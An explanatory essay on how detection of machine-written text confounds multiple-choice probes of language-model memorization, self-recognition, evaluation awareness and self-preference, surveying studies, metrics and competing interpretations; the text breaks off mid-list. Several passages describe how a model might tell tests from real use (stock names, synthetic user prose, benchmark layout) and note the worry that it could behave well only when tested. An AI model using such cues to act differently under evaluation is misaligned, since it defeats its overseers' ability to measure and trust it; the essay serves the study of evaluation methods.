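# How the detection of machine-written text confounds multiple-choice tests of what language models know about their training, themselves and their situation

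## What these tests ask, and where the shortcut enters

A language model is a program trained to predict text using a very large collection of it. Researchers often want to know something about a model that they cannot observe from outside, such as whether a particular novel was in that collection. A common method is to ask the model a multiple-choice question. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prints one such question about *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The prompt gives four versions of the paragraph in which Harry, alone in a railway station, cannot find his train. J. K. Rowling wrote one, and Claude 2.0, a language model from Anthropic, produced the other three by rewording hers. The model being tested must answer with the letter of the passage that is verbatim from the book.

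A model can answer correctly by remembering the book. If its training data included the novel, probably in many copies and alongside many quotations from it, the model may assign Rowling's sentences a higher probability than the rewordings and pick them for that reason.

A model can also choose the right letter without having been trained on Harry Potter. Rowling gives Harry "a trunk he could hardly lift", while two of the paraphrases call the trunk heavy and the third calls it burdensome. In her version Harry tries hard not to panic, and in all three paraphrases he tries to keep calm. She spells out "eleven" and "ten", where the paraphrases use numerals. Her paragraph runs to about 120 words, and the longest paraphrase to fewer than 100. Someone who had never heard of the book could pick the odd one out from any of these differences, or because one version reads like a novel and the other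 three like summaries. A model could do the same, and the researcher would see the same answer, A, as if it had recognized the passage.

Such a question is a multiple-choice probe, a prompt that asks a model to choose among given texts or labels, where researchers take the choice as evidence of a hidden fact. That fact is the target property, in this case whether the model trained on the book. The numerals, the length and the machine-made phrasing are surface cues, features of the text that a model can use without having the target property. AI-text detection means telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. It matters here because the wrong options are so often machine paraphrases, or rewordings by a language model.

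### Why researchers ask the model

Searching a model's training data for a passage, known as a corpus lookup, would be better than asking the model about it, but AI companies mostly keep that data to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, lists training data among the matters on which companies are most opaque. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier models need only one text*, a study of how well models can tell who wrote a passage, that outsiders therefore cannot run corpus lookups on the leading models.

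Well before the current chatbots, privacy researchers were studying the same problem, which they called membership inference. The task is to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given text or other example was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) builds on the observation that models often behave differently on their training data than on new data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) frames the task as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then draws an example either from that dataset or from the wider pool it came from, and an adversary has to say which. The simplest strategy uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts an example badly. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an example with low loss is more likely to be one of them.

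A language model's loss comes from the probabilities it gave to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Some commercial models return only text, so outsiders cannot compute the loss; Duarte and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude as their example. Researchers can still ask the model to recite the book, but chat models may refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, and researchers learn very little from a refusal about what the model remembers. A question with a one-letter answer avoids both problems. Researchers who test for other target properties face the same constraint. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ask models whether a conversation came from a test. They designed the benchmark to work on any model that outsiders can reach through an API, the interface by which programs send prompts and get replies.

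### The four properties

Memorization, the target property in the Harry Potter question, has more than one definition. On the extractable definition, as Duarte and colleagues set it out, a model has memorized a text if some prompt leads it to produce that text. On the discoverable definition, the prompt has to be the text's own beginning, and the model has to supply the rest. The counterfactual definition compares models with one another. Train several copies of a model on data that include a text *x*, and several more on data that leave it out. Then compute

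$$\bar{P}_{\text{with}} - \bar{P}_{\text{without}}$$

where $\bar{P}_{\text{with}}$ is the average performance on *x* of the models that trained on it, and $\bar{P}_{\text{without}}$ is the average for the models that did not. The text counts as memorized if the difference exceeds some threshold. The multiple-choice question is closest in spirit to the counterfactual definition, since it looks for the difference that exposure makes to performance, but an outsider has one finished model and cannot train its twin. Memorization is also narrower than membership. A model can train on a page once and retain nothing of it that any prompt would bring out.

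Self-recognition is a model's ability to pick out text that it generated. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, test it with summaries of news articles. In one format, the model is given two summaries of the same article, its own and one by a person or another model, and must identify which it wrote. In another, it is given a single summary and must answer yes or no to whether it wrote it. They use "self" to mean that the same underlying model wrote the summary and answers the question, and they do not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

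Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it rather than using it. It is one part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) say that a situationally aware model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, be able to recognize which of those stages it is currently in, and know that all this applies to itself. They explain the last requirement with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt and learns facts about the actor without knowing that he is the actor.

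Safety researchers are most interested in whether a model can recognize the stage it is in, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. In Li and colleagues' format, a model reads a transcript (the record of a conversation or a stretch of work) and answers a closed question about whether it comes from evaluation or from deployment (the release of a model to its users). Sorting transcripts correctly does not show that a model would apply the same distinction to its own situation, as the Brad Pitt example illustrates. The two sets of transcripts can also differ in ways that have little to do with testing. Researchers typically gather the deployment transcripts from several companies' models, so the writing style of the model in a transcript can reveal which set the transcript came from.

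Self-preference is a bias, not a kind of knowledge. Developers use language models as judges to grade other models' output, and self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Panickssery and colleagues stress that a model can prefer text it generated without recognizing the text as its own. Their tests of self-recognition and self-preference use the same pairs of summaries and differ only in the question, which is either "which did you write?" or "which is better?" When two summaries are equally good, the second question has no right answer, so researchers look for lopsided choices instead. Surface cues can mislead here too, because a judge that likes long answers and also writes them will appear to favour itself.

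| Property | What the model chooses between | What researchers take the choice to show | Surface cue that comes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | A book's own passage and three machine paraphrases | The model trained on the book | A person wrote the original and a model wrote the rest |
| Self-recognition | Its own text and a text by a person or another model | The model can tell its own output from others' | Length, polish or layout; machine authorship, if the other text is a person's |
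| Evaluation awareness | The labels "evaluation" and "deployment" for a transcript | The model can tell a test from real use | Stock benchmark wording, or the style of the model in the transcript |
| Self-preference | Its own text and someone else's, by quality | The judge favours its own output beyond its merits | Length, or real differences in quality |

### Confounding and shortcuts

Burglaries and ice-cream sales rise and fall together over the year because hot weather raises both, though neither causes the other. Hot weather is a confounder, a factor that goes along with the supposed cause and independently affects the outcome. Anyone who looks only at the cause and the outcome may see a link that isn't there or overestimate a real one. In the Harry Potter question, the supposed cause is that the model trained on a passage, and the outcome is that it picks the passage. Human authorship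 is a confounder because only Rowling's version could have come from the book, and the model can also pick it just because a human wrote it. Human authorship distinguishes the right answer from the others only because the researchers had a model write the wrong options.

A cue can be part of the ability being tested rather than a confounder. If a model recognizes its own summaries by their wordiness, then wordiness is how the recognition works, and Panickssery and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to control for it as a confounder. Whether a cue belongs to an ability or substitutes for it depends on how one defines the ability. For memorization, the cue is fairly clearly a substitute, because a model can spot a paraphrase without remembering the book.

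A model that answers correctly from surface cues alone has taken a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a neural network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions, so on new pictures with the same arrangement it appears to have learned the shapes. Once the positions stop matching the shapes, it does no better than guessing. They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

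Similarly, if the three paraphrases in the Harry Potter question were replaced with passages that people wrote in Rowling's style and at the same length, a model that relied on AI-text detection would have to guess, while a model that remembered the book would still do well.

### Reading the scores

Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right on average, and 50% of two-option questions. The guess rate, which is the share of items on which a model picks the original passage, should be compared with this chance level. Models can also favour a particular letter, so Duarte and colleagues present each item in all 24 possible orders of its four options. A model that always answers A is then right in exactly 6 of the 24 orders, which is again 25%.

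A guess rate far above 25% over many items rules out guessing. It does not identify what the model did instead, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model remembers a passage with probability *r*, independently spots the human-written option with probability *d*, answers correctly if either happens, and otherwise guesses. Its expected guess rate is

$$1 - \tfrac{3}{4}(1-r)(1-d)$$

A model that remembers 60% of the passages and can't detect which option is human-written scores 70%. So does a model that remembers none of the passages but spots the human-written option 60% of the time, and so does one that remembers 20% and spots the human-written option 50% of the time. The score alone therefore can't separate memory from detection, and adding more questions of the same kind only makes the score more precise.

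Questions about single transcripts need a different measure, because some models may answer "evaluation" more readily than others. Li and colleagues ask up to five closed questions about each transcript and use the share of "evaluation" answers as its score, so four out of five gives 0.8. They then report AUROC (AUC in some papers), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, gives the example of a spam filter. At an AUROC of 1.0, the filter always scores a random spam message above a random legitimate one, and at 0.5 it does so half the time, which is chance. If two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4, and two transcripts of real use score 0.6 and 0.2, the test transcript scores higher in three of the four possible test-and-real pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC requires no cut-off between "evaluation"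 and "deployment", and it does not depend on how many transcripts of each kind there are.

Plain accuracy depends on the mix of test and deployment transcripts. If 90 of 100 transcripts come from real use, a model that always answers "deployment" is 90% accurate without distinguishing the two. Balanced accuracy, which the software library scikit-learn provides for imbalanced datasets, averages the accuracy on test transcripts and the accuracy on deployment transcripts. The same model gets 0% on the tests and 100% on the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

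These measures correct for guessing and for lopsided answers or data, but not for surface cues. If a language model wrote the user's messages in every test transcript, and people wrote them in every transcript of real use, a perfect AI-text detector would score an AUROC of 1.0, even if it encoded nothing about what a test is.

### Linear probes

The word "probe" has another use in this field, for a method that involves no question to the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, gives the form as

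$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where *h* stands for the activations at a chosen layer, training on labelled examples sets the weights *W* and the offset *b*, and *g* turns the result into a prediction $\hat{y}$, such as "test" or "real use". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) takes this approach to evaluation awareness.

A multiple-choice probe records a model's answers, while a linear probe tests what information a classifier can extract from the model's activations, whether or not the model would ever put it into an answer. Outsiders cannot use linear probes on a closed model because the method requires access to its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a successful linear probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not whether the model uses that information to make decisions. Linear probes can also be confounded. A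 classifier trained to separate test transcripts from real ones will use any difference between them, so if the test transcripts are machine-written and the real ones are not, it may have learned only to detect AI text.

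## How well models now detect machine-written text

Machine paraphrases can reveal the answers to a quiz only if the model being tested can tell them from human prose. Until recently, researchers had reason to think it couldn't. Desai and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 in which models asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text were biased towards one answer and did worse than trained detectors. These detectors are classifiers built for this task from labelled human and machine writing.

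Evidence published in 2026 contradicted that view. On 30 September, Vals AI, a company that runs independent benchmarks, published *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?*, an evaluation on private writing samples. In it, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at spotting AI prose. The much larger study by Desai and colleagues followed two months later and traced the ability back through two years of models.

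### One text, one prompt

Desai and colleagues give a model a single document and a fixed set of instructions, with no worked examples (a "zero-shot" prompt), no web access and no other document for comparison. The model estimates, from 0 to 1, the share of the ideas (what the text says) and the share of the prose (how it is worded) that AI produced. Each is labeled as AI if its estimate is 0.5 or more. Together the two labels give four kinds of document, one of which is fiction that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas.

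Under this scheme, Rowling's paragraph about the railway station has human ideas and human prose, while each paraphrase has human ideas and AI prose. All four options have the same ideas label, so only the prose label distinguishes the original.

The documents come from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and other writing. Ten models judged the full corpus, and 36,427 of its documents count towards the scores. All 72 models, from 13 labs and released between July 2024 and November 2026, judged a sample of 860 documents. The four kinds of document count equally towards average accuracy. Since two of the four have human prose, a model that always answers "human" scores 50% on prose.

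### The rise since 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 55% on prose, hardly better than always giving that same answer. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 94%.

Detection has improved along with general capability. Desai and colleagues had scores for 61 of the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. These scores had a correlation of 0.94 with detection accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if both the prose and the ideas labels are right. Capability may not be the only cause, because the training data also changed over the same years. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026, and they think exposure to such text likely helps. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs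 goes further and argues that earlier models needed only suitable training data, or good examples in the prompt, to detect machine-written text.

A quiz design that was fairly safe from this confound with GPT-4o may not be safe with newer models. If newer models outscore older ones on a multiple-choice test that uses machine paraphrases, either better memory or better detection of AI text could explain the higher scores.

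Because the 24 datasets are public, some models may have trained on them. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories that people published, or models generated, after both models' training data ended. Prose accuracy was lower on these stories than on the older fiction by 0.5 points for Opus 5.5 and 1.6 points for Sol, so memorized benchmark answers can't account for much of their accuracy.

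### False alarms

A false positive is a human text that a detector labels as AI-written, a mistake that would steer a model away from the original in a quiz. Among 9,687 English documents that people certainly or almost certainly wrote, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Opus 5.5 and Sol each flagged 0.10%, or about ten documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector from Pangram Labs, flagged none. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), flagged 2.15%.

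The rates were higher on recent news. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, of which Pangram labelled 812 human. Carbon labelled 0.5% of those 812 as AI, Fable 5.2 labelled 1.8%, and DeepSeek 20.6%. Nobody knows whether people or models wrote these articles, so some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs. The first set of figures is the better guide for a quiz about a novel from 1997, and in those figures the leading models almost never mistake human prose for machine-written text.

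### Human ideas in machine prose

Even open-weight models now easily identify documents written entirely by machine, but the kind of document closest to a machine paraphrase is much harder to label. The table gives the share of documents in the 860-document sample whose prose each system labelled correctly.

| System | Wholly human | Wholly AI | Human ideas in AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
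| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0% | 95.8% | 77.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 99.1% | 92.7% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open-weight) | 99.6% | 89.5% | 51.4% |
| ProseLens (trained detector) | 100.0% | 93.4% | 48.2% |

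The best open-weight model is almost 20 points behind Fable 5.2 in the last column, but some of the cheaper closed models do no better. On the full corpus, Opus 5.5 got 82% of these documents right, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 52% and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 39%. The strength of the surface cue therefore depends heavily on which model a researcher tests.

The 81% probably understates how detectable a full paraphrase is. Desai and colleagues put a human text in this category if it has passed through a language model, however lightly the model edited it. One of their datasets includes versions in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words, and those are unlikely to be reliably detectable. They left Pangram out of this column because it calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. The paraphrases of the Harry Potter passage reword nearly every sentence, which gives a detector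 far more evidence.

Models can do this without a long prompt. Desai and colleagues tested four prompts on Sol with about 5,500 documents, from a bare question to full instructions with definitions and structured reasoning. Accuracy on human ideas in AI prose was 73% with the bare question and 77% with the full prompt. The instructions made a large difference only for the ideas label, which doesn't help in a quiz of this kind.

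### What gives a text away

The prompt asks each model to quote its evidence. Models often cite hedged assertions as a reason for labelling prose AI-written. When judging ideas, they cite explicitly stated themes and morals as signs of AI, and precise factual or technical detail as a sign of a person. In one test story, about a lantern and a firefly, the plot came from a model and the wording from a person. Fable 5.2 labelled both correctly. It attributed the wording to a human because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size", and the ideas to AI because of stock choices and a moral that opens with "From that day on". A paraphrase keeps the plot and moral of its original, so the useful cues in a quiz are in the wording.

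Such explanations aren't a reliable account of how a model reached its verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations of wholly human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. Desai and colleagues then took the 190 documents in the sample that mention a year and changed every year to 2026. At most four verdicts per label changed for Opus 5.5, Sol or Carbon, no more than between two runs of the same prompt. Opus 5.5's verdicts therefore didn't depend on the dates it cited. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts did depend on dates to some extent, since 29 of its ideas verdicts switched to AI.

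### Which lab's model wrote it

Even when every option in a test is machine-written, a model can tell some of them apart by the lab they came from. Desai and colleagues assembled 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs, and asked five models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight labs, they were right 35%, 20% and 12% of the time, respectively. They almost never named the exact version of a recent model. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026.

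The 98% slightly overstates the models' ability, because they guess the famous labs when unsure. Fable 5.2 is right 51% of the time when it answers "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answers "OpenAI". Some of its errors may also occur because one lab's texts really do resemble another's. All three models attribute at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output.

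Many of the cues here are small punctuation habits. According to the models' explanations, GPT texts use curly quotation marks and omit the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Transcripts in tests of evaluation awareness can contain the same cues.

None of the three models was best at identifying its own lab's writing. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 95.7% of Claude texts, 97.7% of OpenAI texts and 99.7% of Google texts. In the check with new stories, both Opus 5.5 and Sol scored Sol's stories above Opus 5.5's, which Desai and colleagues take to mean that the models' recognition of their own writing had minimal effect. Telling labs apart is evidently a different skill from self-recognition, at which models often fail.

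### Rewriting, imitation and familiar authors

Most detectors have more trouble when machine text imitates a person's style. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI had three leading models write 297 passages from plain prompts and another 297 in the style of a particular author, after showing the model five of that author's real passages. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that none of the three commercial detectors missed more than 0.7% of the plain passages, but that their detection rates fell steeply on the imitations. A model that paraphrases Rowling also has her prose in front of it, but it is told to reword her, which would tend to make its text less like hers.

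Repeated rewriting by language models makes a text's origin harder to detect, but only gradually. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, took research ideas from 846 computer science papers and had language models propose their own ideas for the same problems. Models then summarized both sets and paraphrased the summaries four more times, so all the wording was machine-written. Trained classifiers tried to identify which ideas came from humans. The best classifier scored 92% after the first round of rewriting and 63% after the fifth (on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms). Running both sides of a comparison through a model once therefore doesn't guarantee that they become indistinguishable.

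Models can also recognize famous authors, which gives them a further cue unrelated to machine writing. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the person who wrote a text. On stories and novel excerpts that appeared after its training data ended, and that it therefore can't have memorized, Fable 5.2 named every author with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, and 4% of those with no profile there. Similarly, a model that knows Rowling's style from other books might favour her sentences in a passage it had never trained on. Some of this recognition rests on content, which the paraphrases share. When Gemini 4 Argon rewrote 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, with instructions to disguise the style and keep the meaning, Opus 5.5 still named 27.5 of the authors on average, compared with 32 before the rewriting.

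### From whole documents to quiz options

The documents in this study average 751 words, while the options in a quiz like the Harry Potter one are about 110 words long and so contain fewer cues. Even in lab naming, where most of the texts are long, Argon's accuracy was 94.7% on texts of 500 to 999 words and about 99% on those above 1,000, though Opus 5.5 stayed near 98% throughout.

Studies of trained systems suggest that a short passage can be enough to identify machine-written text or its source. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram lost little accuracy on passages under 50 words, while other detectors became less reliable. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system to attribute texts of 90 to 220 words to one of five model families, where chance is 20%. It was right 99.7% of the time on the kinds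 of text and model versions it had trained on, 84% on newer versions, and 74% when both the version and the kind of text were new. Text the length of a quiz item therefore contains cues to its source, but a general-purpose model without such training may pick up fewer of them.

The format of a quiz works in the model's favour. Desai and colleagues show one text at a time and ask for a verdict, but a quiz puts the original beside three paraphrases and says that exactly one is genuine. Suppose a model labels each option separately, never mistakes the original for AI, and picks at random among the options it has labelled human. If it misses each paraphrase independently with probability *m*, its expected guess rate is

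$$\frac{1-(1-m)^4}{4m}$$

Fable 5.2 misses 19% of documents with human ideas in AI prose, which gives a guess rate of 75%. GLM-5.3 misses 47%, which gives a guess rate of 49%. A model that does little better than a coin toss on single paraphrases would therefore still score almost twice the 25% expected from random guessing. In practice, the misses would tend to occur together, because one model wrote all three paraphrases from the same passage. If a model either detects all three or misses all three, the guess rates rise to 86% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GLM-5.3.

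Comparing the options directly should make detection easier still, since the original only has to look less machine-made than the others. Opus 5.5 caught 93.0% of machine prose in the full corpus at the standard cut-off, and 96.1% when Desai and colleagues allowed it to flag up to 1% of human documents as AI. So it had rated some of the machine texts it missed at the standard cut-off as more machine-like than nearly all the human ones.

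The two tasks also involve different questions. Desai and colleagues asked models outright who wrote the text, and most of the models reasoned at length before answering. In a memorization quiz, the question is about a book and the model answers with one letter. A model that can detect AI text may not use that ability when the question is about something else. Its guess rates on books it cannot have seen test more directly whether it does.

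## Three views of what a high score shows

Duarte and colleagues already include books published too late for the model to have trained on. Their baseline is how often the model guesses correctly on those books, and they suspect that it trained on an older book only if it scores much higher on that book. Researchers disagree about how much such a comparison shows, and they have similar disagreements about self-recognition and evaluation awareness.

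On the baseline view, a score well above a suitable baseline shows that the model has the property being tested. On the shortcut view, most high scores show only that the model followed surface cues. On the inclusive view, following such cues is sometimes part of having the property. A person can consistently hold different views for different tests, such as the baseline view for tests of memorization and the inclusive view for tests of evaluation awareness.

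### The baseline view

On the baseline view, the cue exists but can't explain a difference in guess rate between old and new books. The questions have the same format for both, so an ability to spot the human passage should raise both rates.

The formula given earlier for the expected guess rate, $1-\tfrac{3}{4}(1-r)(1-d)$, makes this exact. Here *r* is the chance that the model remembers a passage and *d* the chance that it spots the human one. On new books *r* is zero. Subtracting the new-book rate from the suspect-book rate leaves $\tfrac{3}{4}r(1-d)$, which is zero for a model that remembers nothing, however well it detects AI text. A researcher can even recover *r*:

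$$r = \frac{G_{\text{suspect}} - G_{\text{new}}}{1 - G_{\text{new}}}$$

where *G* is the guess rate on each group. A model that scores 70% on new books and 85% on a suspect one would remember half of the suspect book's passages.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) make the same argument with AUROC in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*. They gave OpenAI's models the quiz on books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. Their AUROC is the probability that a model has a higher guess rate on a book from before its training cutoff than on a book from after it. A perfect AI-text detector that had trained on none of the books would get every question right in both groups, so all the books would tie and the AUROC would be about 50%.

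Duarte and colleagues also gave the quiz to people, who did only slightly better than guessing and no better on the suspect books than on the new ones. The researchers conclude that only training on the books explains the models' accuracy. This argument is weaker than the subtraction argument because it works only if models can't use cues that people miss.

The subtraction works only if *d* is the same for both groups of books. If a model remembers nothing but spots the human passage 60% of the time in old books and 40% of the time in new ones, and guesses otherwise, a gap of 15 points still appears. Rosenblat and colleagues recognize that changes in vocabulary and style over time could cause this problem, so they compared two models with the same training cutoff, reasoning that a shift in the language would affect both. But one model was much smaller, and may have been worse at exploiting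 such a shift as well as at remembering books.

Better detection causes a different problem. As *d* approaches 1, the gap shrinks towards zero even for a model that remembers every page, so finding no gap is no longer evidence that the model didn't train on the book. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge this too.

Similar reasoning also appears outside research on memorization. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) accept that models tend to claim whichever text they judge better as their own. They then estimate how well a model would distinguish its own writing from that of a rival with the same rating on a public leaderboard. The estimates for most models are still above chance, and the paper concludes that some models have a practical ability to recognize their own text.

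### The shortcut view

A score supports a claim only if the score would be less likely if the claim were false. If the rule "choose the longer text" scores as well as a model does, the model's score gives no reason to credit it with self-recognition. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) center their study of computer code, *Style, Not Self*, on this comparison. They asked language models to pick out their own programs from pairs, then scored simple rules on the same pairs, such as choosing the longer program or the one with a written description of what it does. They also removed such features from the code to see whether the models' accuracy fell.

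Neither test is conclusive alone. A rule can match a model's score even if the model uses a different method, so Barkhordar and Thapa also check whether the model tends to pick the longer program in individual pairs. Stripping the code may remove more than the cue, and they concede that code with generic variable names may not look like any model's work. But a classifier they trained on the stripped code could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so the code still contained information about authorship that the language models failed to use.

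A score well below chance can be more revealing than a high one. A model with no self-recognition and no cue to follow should score around chance, but one that claims the best answer as its own should score well below chance whenever its rival is stronger. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues report this pattern in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). Weaker models tended to claim stronger models' answers, and the overall pattern hardly changed when models were asked which answer they preferred. They infer that models look for the "best" answer regardless of who wrote it. It is hard to see how a model that could recognize its own writing would disown it so consistently.

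*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies the argument to linear probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers often train such probes on benchmark questions and casual chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions, and the probe then labelled most of them as tests. She writes that the probe conflated "being evaluated" with "looking like a benchmark."

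Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. When she trained a linear probe on data in which layout no longer predicted purpose, the probe did learn to separate the two purposes. In its careful form, the shortcut view holds only that the test failed to measure the property, which the model may or may not have.

### The inclusive view

A model might notice that the characters in a request have stock names and that the "user" writes like a language model, and conclude that a researcher invented the scenario to test it. The conclusion is right and the reasoning is sensible. Similarly, a student who recognizes a practice exam from its cover sheet knows that it is a practice exam. If the teacher removes the cover sheet and the student is fooled, this shows that the student had relied on the cover sheet, but the student still knew the first time. So the inclusive view also predicts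 that a score will collapse when researchers remove a cue, even though such a collapse looks like the best evidence for the shortcut view.

Working definitions of evaluation awareness allow this argument. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, uses the term for a model's capability and tendency to notice that it is being evaluated. This definition doesn't restrict how the model notices. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation. The model relies on conspicuous signs, such as the look of a test question, and they still count this as awareness.

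The most explicit defence of a similar idea concerns introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) discusses a model that estimates its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The model can't read the setting, so it infers the temperature from how erratic its own text is. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting influenced the text and the text led to the report. They draw on philosophical accounts in which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's.

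Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. He can now say correctly whether he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected, since anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues argue that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, similarly excludes anything a model could infer from its own earlier output, though he calls the ability to make such inferences important and useful in practice.

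How far the inclusive view reaches depends on whether the property concerns the model's surroundings, its own character or its past.

The view is strong for evaluation awareness, because the thermometer objection doesn't apply. Whether a model is being tested is a fact about its surroundings, and anyone can learn such facts only from outward signs. A model that behaves differently when tested is also just as worrying whether it recognized the test from synthetic prose or from something subtler.

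The model does have to draw the conclusion, however, because it can detect that a language model wrote a message without believing that the message is a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces the scoring instructions for the benchmark EvalAwareBench, which similarly give a model no credit for mentioning a problem's formatting instructions unless it connects them to being evaluated. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, take a position between the shortcut and inclusive views on similar grounds. They argue that the smallest models they studied match patterns without understanding the evaluation, while somewhat larger ones also reason about its purpose. A multiple-choice probe blurs this distinction, because the question already mentions the idea of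 a test and the model only has to choose a label.

The model must also be able to use the cue in its own situation. The style of the answers in a transcript can help a reader tell tests from real use, but a model in a real conversation lacks this cue because it is writing the answers itself. It could, however, notice synthetic prose in the user's messages. The inclusive view therefore covers only some of the cues that raise a score on transcripts.

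**Self-recognition.** It is arguable whether recognizing a text by its style counts as self-recognition. A novelist who finds an unsigned page in a drawer may recognize it by its rhythm and pet phrases, and we would normally say that she recognized her own work. A model with no record of having written a text has little besides style to judge by. Panickssery and colleagues made a version of this point when they objected to controlling for wordiness. Song and colleagues' requirement, however, would exclude recognition by style if an outside reader could identify the author equally well.

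Even without that requirement, the model has to be judging by its own style. A model that reasons "I write long answers, and this one is about my usual length" is making a judgement about itself, while one that always claims the longer text is not. Both give the same answer when the other text is terse, but only the second will claim a text wordier than its own. It also matters what "self" means. St. Amand and colleagues note that it could cover one running copy of a model, a whole model family, or AI-generated text in general. Under the last meaning, detecting AI text is self-recognition, but few people who worry about a model favouring its own copies use "self" that broadly.

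The inclusive view does not work for memorization. Whether a model trained on a book is a fact about its past, and the model can recognize human prose either way. Under the counterfactual definition, memorization is the difference in performance between a model that trained on the passage and a twin that didn't. Both could spot the paraphrases, so that skill does not contribute to the difference.

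### Where the views part

Four questions decide between these views, one for each property.

1. **Does a baseline cancel the cue?** In a memorization quiz it does if the human passages are equally easy to spot in the suspect books and the new ones, and if the model doesn't already get nearly everything right. Whether real collections of books meet those conditions is a matter for experiment.

2. **Does self-recognition survive when length and quality are held equal?** If a model can still pick out its own text from a rival's text that is just as long and just as good, the main shortcuts can't be responsible. If it can't, a defender of the inclusive view would have to show that the model knew its own typical length or quality, and wasn't just choosing the longer or better text.

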